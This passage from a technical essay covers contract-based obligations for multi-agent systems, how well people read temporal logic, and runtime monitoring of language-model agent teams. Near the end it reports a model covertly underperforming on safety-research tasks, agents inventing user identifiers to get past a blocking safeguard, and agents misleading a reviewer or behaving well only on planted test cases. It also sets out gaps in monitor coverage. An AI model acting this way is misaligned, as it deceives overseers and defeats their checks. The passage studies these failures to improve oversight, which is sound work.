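Contract algebra has a similar conflict between exactness and readability. Narter and colleagues note that eliminating hidden variables exactly can produce an automaton that no LTL formula can express. Their method may return a formula that is stricter than the exact result, and someone reading it could conclude that the team needs more from an agent than it does.

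### How well people read temporal logic

Two researchers at Brown University once attended a talk about planning robot behavior with LTL. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, to test how well students and researchers understand LTL. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated these tasks with other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers:

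| Study | Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| First | 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| First | 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Second | 24 people at or connected with a temporal-logic symposium | 20% | 34% |
| Second | 31 engineering students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| Second | 24 engineering students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

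The questions varied between groups, so the rows are not directly comparable. The symposium group, for example, also answered questions about a version of LTL for finite traces. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. People have to read the obligations an algorithm produces, but somebody usually has to write the global specification first.

In the first study, the most common mistake in writing was leaving out an "always". Without its □, ψ₂ would restrict robot 2 only at the second step of the trace. A common mistake in reading was forgetting that p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen eventually. About half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud.

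This mistake would reverse the meaning of some very short duties. The stricter contract from the first section, ¬(q U ¬p), requires agent 1 to keep p true at any step if q has held at all earlier steps. The formula q U ¬p means that p fails at some step and that q holds until then. A reader who forgets that p must fail would think that q U ¬p is also true when q holds forever. The contract would then seem to forbid both agents from keeping their promises forever, when it is meant to make them do so.

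### How well people notice a wrong specification

Siu and colleagues tested whether people could approve or reject specifications in signal temporal logic (STL). Sixty-two adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, looked at maps from a game of capture the flag, each with a specification that restricted the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

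Participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. At the crossing, a reader might likewise picture robot 2 waiting once and then crossing, and approve the duty without considering that robot 1 might always come back.

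Participants who knew more about formal methods scored only a little higher, and those familiar with the subject were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people construct examples. Fifty-five adults took part, and most judged ten specifications each for a similar game, answering only "valid" or "invalid". Two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that met it before answering "invalid". In one group, a program also checked whether the paths met the specification.

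| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy. People who accepted an invalid specification had often drawn correct examples. They understood the specification well enough to find paths it permitted, but they missed the losing path.

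These experiments may underestimate engineers who know their own system. Most participants were new to formal methods, everyone was new to the game, and each experiment took a single session. The specifications were also longer than ψ₂, which has eight symbols without its parentheses, compared with 17 to 49 in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second. Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend toward more mistakes on complex specifications. So there is little direct evidence that limiting the size of a certificate makes it easier to judge.

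No published study appears to have tested whether people can read synthesized multi-agent obligations. In the experiments above, participants judged one specification at a time and never had to decide whether several agents' obligations would together satisfy a global specification. The nearest evidence comes from *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), a survey and experiment with automotive engineers at Bosch. The engineers found it difficult to identify refinement inconsistencies, where the requirements for the parts do not fit the requirement for the whole.

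### Fixed patterns and plain language

Replacing free-form formulas with a fixed collection of patterns is the remedy best supported by tests on people. A pattern names a common requirement, such as one event always following another, so the reader only has to know what fills each slot. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two controlled experiments with 216 participants, in which patterns were easier to understand than both LTL and a language for monitoring streams of events. In another experiment, by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants wrote specifications, and those who used patterns made fewer mistakes overall. A synthesis algorithm could search only for obligations that fit such patterns, but it would then fail for teams that need an obligation outside the collection.

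Translating specifications into English has helped less. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, decision trees or indented English text. Participants preferred the text but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only cause of their errors.

Readers also infer more from ordinary words than the words state. When Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students for a formula for "Blue will turn on", some wrote one that also required the blue light to be off now. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) connects mistakes in LTL with such implied meanings. "Robot 2 gives way" similarly suggests that robot 2 will cross afterwards, but ψ₂ does not require this.

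Language models can now write such translations automatically. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has them explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula expresses, so that people without training in logic can compare the two. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) turns a formula back into English and uses a language model, rather than a person, to check whether the result matches the original instruction. Neither comparison works directly for a synthesized duty, because no one wrote an instruction for it. For example, ψ₂ comes from a specification that doesn't mention giving way.

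Designers can also shorten duties by choosing a suitable vocabulary, such as "robot i yields in the queue" in Adalat and colleagues' warehouse. The duty then takes one line, but its meaning depends on a definition that the reader may never look up. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter in which trained computer scientists who read specifications about familiar things tended to reason informally about the things themselves instead of following the logic. A reader who thinks they know what "yields" means could make the same mistake.

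### Examples and faulty parts

Examples work better when the reader has a narrower question. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people described a behavior through an interface based on temporal logic, then watched clips of an agent behaving that way. Participants without training in logic interpreted and wrote these queries well, but some had trouble with constraints and with relations between agents, which are central to a team's obligations. The clips also show only some of the behavior that a formula permits, but someone approving an obligation has to consider all of it.

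Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find revealing cases to show the reader, such as paths that only just satisfy an STL specification. For ψ₂, a useful example would be a trace in which robot 1 returns after every crossing and robot 2 waits forever. They have not tested this. The Bosch study tested explanations of counterexamples, and engineers felt more comfortable with the verification results afterwards. But the experiment had no control group, and comfort is weak evidence of understanding, given how confident Siu and colleagues' participants were in their wrong answers.

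If an agent cannot meet a duty, the reader also needs to know which part is impossible. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) split an STL formula into parts and calculate whether a robot could satisfy each one. A language model then explains the impossible parts to the operator. They tested the method in simulations and with small drones, but did not measure whether operators understood the explanations.

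Splitting can change what the formula requires. "Wait at the door until it opens, within 60 seconds" becomes "wait at the door for the full 60 seconds" and "the door opens within 60 seconds". The method may therefore reject a task the robot could carry out. It can also miss a conflict, because a robot may be able to satisfy each part but not all of them together. At the crossing, for example, Robot 1 can satisfy safe or cross₁ but not both, so checking each part separately would not reveal the conflict.

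## Use in overseeing teams of AI agents

Once people have settled on a set of duties, a program can check whether the agents fulfill them. Such checks could help people oversee language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do next and act through tool calls, such as editing a file or issuing a refund. Nobody can predict everything such an agent will do, and having a person approve every call would remove much of the benefit of delegating the work.

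Local duties could help an overseer in several ways:

- Each agent can have its own monitor, a program that reads events as they occur and reports whether the agent has broken its duty.
- If the duties are sufficient and the team still violates the global specification, then some agent broke its duty or an assumption about the environment was false. The monitors can show which.
- An engineer can replace one agent with another that keeps the same duty, without checking the whole team again.
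- Monitors can also watch the assumptions. If one fails, the overseer learns that the guarantee no longer holds, possibly before any harm occurs.

### A coder, a reviewer and a deployer

Suppose three language-model agents maintain a website. The coder writes new versions of the software, the reviewer approves or rejects them, and the deployer puts them into service. The global specification is that the deployer never deploys a version unless the reviewer has approved that version. For each version v, this is

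Φᵥ = (¬deployᵥ U approveᵥ) ∨ □¬deployᵥ

The deployer does not see the reviewer make its decision. It sees only a shared log, which may contain an approval record for v. Its natural duty is therefore the same formula with the record in place of the approval:

Dᵥ = (¬deployᵥ U recordᵥ) ∨ □¬deployᵥ

This duty alone is not sufficient, because the log might contain a record that matches no approval. The contract quotient gives the missing part: the rest of the team may assume Dᵥ and must ensure Φᵥ. The rest of the team does not control deployᵥ, so we eliminate it by considering the worst case, as with the vehicle's speed in the emergency-braking system. The worst case that Dᵥ permits is a deployment as soon as the record appears. The remaining requirement is then

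Lᵥ = (¬recordᵥ U approveᵥ) ∨ □¬recordᵥ

In words, no approval record for v may appear in the log before the reviewer approves v. This still concerns everyone who can write to the log. The simplest way to divide it is to reserve approval records for the reviewer:

- **Coder:** never write an approval record.
- **Reviewer:** write an approval record for v only after approving v.
- **Deployer:** never write an approval record, and deploy v only if the log contains one for v.

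The duties also need the assumption that every record in the log comes unchanged from one of the three agents. If the deployer deploys v, then by its duty the log already contained a record for v. Neither the coder nor the deployer wrote that record, so the reviewer did, and must have approved v first.

The duties are thus sufficient, and each agent can fulfill its own duties regardless of what the others do. But they do not require progress, because a team that never deploys anything also fulfills them. If the team must release software, the global specification also needs a liveness requirement, for example that every submitted version eventually receives a decision.

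### Authentic records

The assumption about the log needs technical safeguards. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives conditions for keeping a reliable record of another party's responses. Only one routine may add entries. That routine must authenticate the source of each response and copy the response correctly. Nothing may change or remove existing entries. In the example, the log could require the reviewer's cryptographic signature on each approval record.

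The record must also identify the version exactly. If it lists only a branch such as "main", the coder can change the code after the approval. The record should contain a hash, a short string computed from the software that in practice changes whenever the software does. The deployer then computes the hash again before deploying, to check that it matches the record.

Valid signatures can still leave a gap between two safeguards. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a case in which a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias, and a second program then replaces the alias with an attacker's bank account. The second program's signature shows that it produced the final instruction, but not that it looked up the right account. The same could happen if a tool converted "release 7" into the hash of some other code.

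Their prototype requires separate evidence for each such conversion. It allowed no harmful actions in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best incomplete combination of safeguards allowed a harmful action in 65.6 percent of them. The researchers, who run a security company, designed the attacks to test the prototype's own conditions, so these figures do not predict its success against real attackers.

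With signatures and hashes in place, the monitors in the deployment example would catch some failures and miss others:

| Failure | Which monitor reports it |
|---|---|
| The deployer deploys a version without a record | the deployer's |
| The coder changes an approved version, and the deployer deploys the result | the deployer's, since the new hash has no record |
| The coder tries to write an approval record | the coder's |
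| The reviewer approves one version and writes a record for another | the reviewer's |
| The log accepts a record without a valid signature | the log's, as a failed assumption |
| An outsider signs a record with the reviewer's stolen key | none, unless someone compares the log with the reviewer's actions |
| The coder deploys through a command line that no monitor watches | none |
| The reviewer approves a version without reading it | none |

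After an invalid signature, the overseer can stop all deployments before the deployer relies on the record. If the monitors sit between the agents and their tools, they can also block a forbidden call, as a shield does.

In the last row, the careless reviewer has fulfilled its duty, because the global specification requires only that an approval exist. A stricter duty could require the reviewer to open every changed file and run the tests before approving. A monitor can verify both steps from the tool calls, but a reviewer that opens every file can still overlook an error.

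### Runtime contracts for language-model agents

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built monitors of this kind for individual agents. Their system, ContrAgent, works as follows:

1. For each event, it evaluates a fixed set of tests, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. None of these tests uses a language model.
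2. A contract combines the tests with the operators of LTL, interpreted over finite sequences because an agent's session ends. The assumption can refer only to things the agent does not control, such as tool results and user input. The guarantee can also refer to the agent's own actions.
3. The assumption and the guarantee each correspond to a finite automaton. ContrAgent does not build these automata in full. It keeps the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied and updates it after every event.
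4. Before a call runs, ContrAgent checks whether it would permanently violate a contract. If so, it blocks the call, redirects it to a safe alternative or refers it to a person, and tells the agent why.

In one example, an agent must obtain approval before issuing a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. ContrAgent rejects a $50 refund even after approval. If the agent must eventually confirm every refund, a missing confirmation is not yet a violation during the session, because the agent could still send it. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unfinished duty and reports a violation if the agent still does not fulfill it.

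A language model can draft the contracts from policy documents. Software translates the contracts back into English for a person to review and checks the full set for contradictions.

ContrAgent distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption. The other agents are part of the deployer's environment, so the deployer's contract could treat an invalid approval record as a failed assumption. But the verdict at the end of a session can miss a violation if an assumption fails later. Abadi and Lamport found this defect in the plain reading of a contract as A → G (if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee). Suppose the deployer deploys an unapproved version, and an invalid record then appears in the log. The assumption is false for the session as a whole, so the final verdict does not count the deployer's violation. ContrAgent also computes a verdict after each event, and an overseer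 who wants to know which agent is at fault should look for the first violation in those verdicts.

### Four benchmarks

Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source monitoring software was the starting point for ContrAgent. They tested ContrAgent on live agents with SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, some of which the rules forbid. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

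| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent.

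The other three benchmarks used recorded behavior. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. Across 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. It took its list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's own task descriptions, but a company may not have such a list. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, it found 87.0 percent of the unsafe ones, and 97.0 percent of the records it flagged were unsafe.

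τ²-bench shows how a correct result can conceal broken rules. Claude 3.7 reached the correct result in all four attempts on 60, 36 and 25 percent of the tasks in three domains, but on no task did it also follow every rule in all four. Most of the violations were minor, since the rules forbid writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the percentages of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts were 59, 26 and 19. Claude 3.7 is well behind current models, so these rates say little about how often today's agents break rules.

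A check took a median of 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds per call on a laptop, depending on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, Xiao and colleagues compared it with a classifier, which takes about 50 milliseconds, and a language-model filter, which takes about 500 milliseconds.

### From one agent to a team

ContrAgent can test whether one agent reads data that another wrote, but it checks each contract separately and does not check whether one agent's guarantee ensures another's assumption. Xiao and colleagues leave the decomposition of contracts for teams to future work.

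Ciliberto and colleagues prove a theorem that combines local guarantees into a global one. In their system, an agent must submit every tool call with a formal proof that the call preserves the agreed constraints. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The constraints hold even if an agent is malicious, as long as the tool descriptions are accurate and the agent cannot bypass the Airlock.

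The theorem is about combining modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. For each module, an engineer proves that its model covers every change its tools can make to its records, and that the records continue to match the outside world. Both properties hold for the combined system if running one module never changes another in a way that the second module's model excludes. An engineer could use this to show that an approval log and a deployment tool work correctly together. But the modules are sets of tools, and the paper covers only one agent under one contract, so the theorem does not provide a way to derive a coder or reviewer agent's obligations to the team.

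*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behavior. It found no general framework for verifying a team from separate proofs about its members. Two of the studies verify multi-agent systems, but both treat the team as a single automaton. The survey lists contracts between agents as an open problem. It may have missed some work, because one person selected the studies and a later check found 11 relevant papers it did not include.

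*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the problem. It assigns each role, such as coder or reviewer, a contract that lists its required inputs and outputs, and adds structured messages and checks between stages. On a set of short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. A language model classified the failures. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the contracts, and the paper does not prove that the contracts are sufficient for a team goal.

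*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides a team-wide limit among agents. An agent may delegate work with a separate budget of money, time or computation, but the delegated budgets must together fit within the original one. This resembles the two machines that share a power supply. The paper mentions a team of four agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. A total budget would have stopped them, but such limits cannot express an approval rule.

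*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may come closest to automatic derivation. It studied 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. One AI agent described the purpose of each call. A second, which did not see the code, used this description to derive the constraints that the surrounding program should check. A third extracted the checks that the code contains. The programs failed to meet 63 percent of the expected constraints, and only 5.3 percent of the calls satisfied all of theirs. People reviewed the analysis at every step. However, each call's expected constraints come from the purpose of that call, not from a goal for the whole team.

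No published work appears to have automatically synthesized obligations for a team of language-model agents from a global specification and proved them sufficient. The deployment example needed only a short calculation, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle for simple rules. Writing the right specification and making every relevant event visible may be harder.

### Who writes the global specification

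In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose proving that an AI system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Critics doubt that such models and specifications can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the world, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model.

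Derived duties have the same weakness, since an error in the global specification affects every duty derived from it. Language models can help write specifications, but they make mistakes. Dantas and colleagues report one benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. For LTL, a tool from 2023 translated 44.4 percent of cases correctly by itself and 86.11 percent when people helped resolve ambiguities. Current models may do better, but someone still has to check the result.

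This objection is much weaker for the deployment rule than for a requirement such as "the software must not harm users". The deployment rule refers to approvals and deployments, which a company's own software can record, so it needs no definition of harm or model of society. Spending limits and access rights are similar. Derived duties can therefore be useful long before anyone can specify safe behavior in general, but they guarantee only compliance with the rules that someone has written.

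### Events that no monitor sees

A monitor can check only the events in its vocabulary. On recorded SOPBench runs in which agents had broken the rules, ContrAgent's contracts caught about 75 percent of the violations. Giving the monitor perfect information about the most important event raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the contracts did not cover the remaining cases. On AgentDojo, 82 percent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, and some changed only what the agent told the user.

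An agent might also achieve a forbidden effect with a different tool, as when the coder deploys through the command line. The most reliable remedy is to remove the capability. If only the deployer has credentials for the production server, the coder cannot deploy. Weng and colleagues rank such restrictions above checks in code, which a bug can defeat, and above instructions in a prompt, which a model may ignore. In the systems they studied, 67 percent of the constraints on the prompt were only requests to the model.

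### When an assumption is false

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider this too brittle for language-model agents and propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as the environment departs further from the assumption. This requires measuring the departure, which researchers can do for quantities such as speed and time but not for the meaning of a plan.

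The deployment example does not need gradual contracts, because stopping all deployments is a safe response to an invalid signature. An assumption that fails unnoticed, as with the stolen key, is a harder problem, because a monitor can give early warning only of failures it can observe.

Statistical monitors can sometimes warn of a violation without identifying its cause. Dantas and colleagues describe one that learns from recorded runs how an agent usually behaves. In a single study of driving scenarios, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms.

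### Agents that do not always behave the same way

A language-model agent may fulfill a duty in 99 sessions and fail in the next. This matters little if a monitor can block every violation. But a monitor cannot make a reviewing agent finish its work or read carefully, so an overseer can only estimate how often the agent fulfills such duties.

As with separately trained reinforcement learners, the probabilities that individual agents keep their duties give a lower bound on the probability that they all do, even if their failures are related. If each of three agents keeps its duty with probability 0.99, all three do so with probability at least 0.97. Bensalem and colleagues use the same bound for three layers of safeguards around one agent. These probabilities are hard to estimate because each step of a session depends on earlier ones, and the estimates become outdated when the underlying model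 changes. After replacing an agent, the overseer can reuse the proof of sufficiency but needs new evidence that the replacement keeps its duty.

Related failures matter most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the coder introduces a serious bug in 10 percent of versions, and the reviewer misses 10 percent of serious bugs in general. If the reviewer is equally good at finding this coder's bugs, 1 percent of versions pass review with a serious bug. But if both agents use the same model, the reviewer may miss the same bugs the coder tends to introduce, and the figure could be as high as 10 percent. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models are trained on much of the same data.

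### What a blocked agent does next

Blocking a call prevents one violation but doesn't complete the task. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a safeguard blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the permitted route was closed, they often invented user identifiers to get around the restriction.

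A plan made in advance can reduce this problem. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan, and software checks it against the rules before the first tool call. If a monitor later blocks a call, the agent can see which steps the plan still allows. On 207 tasks with four models, the agents broke none of the specified rules and completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative. Here too, a language model drafts the specifications and people check them. The method plans for a single agent, so a blocked deployer could learn that it needs an approval, but the plan would not oblige a reviewer to provide one.

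### Poor work that breaks no rule

The careless reviewer is the hardest case for this kind of oversight. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16 percent on matched tasks framed as research on making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. A monitor that checks only permissions and the order of tool calls would find nothing wrong with such work unless a duty sets a standard for the result.

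One agent can also mislead another without breaking a rule. Bensalem and colleagues describe agents that form false beliefs from messages that are each harmless on their own. A coder's comments might similarly persuade the reviewer that a dangerous line of code is safe. The reviewer would then approve the version, the log would contain an authentic record, and all three agents would have fulfilled their duties.

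An overseer can test the quality of the reviews directly, for example by submitting versions with known bugs and counting how many the reviewer finds. This measures the reviewer's average performance but does not show whether any particular approval was careful. A reviewer that recognizes the planted bugs might be careful only with those versions.

The derived duties still limit the damage. A reviewer that approves everything cannot release its own code if it is unable to write or deploy software. A harmful version reaches users only if the coder also produces one, by mistake or on purpose.
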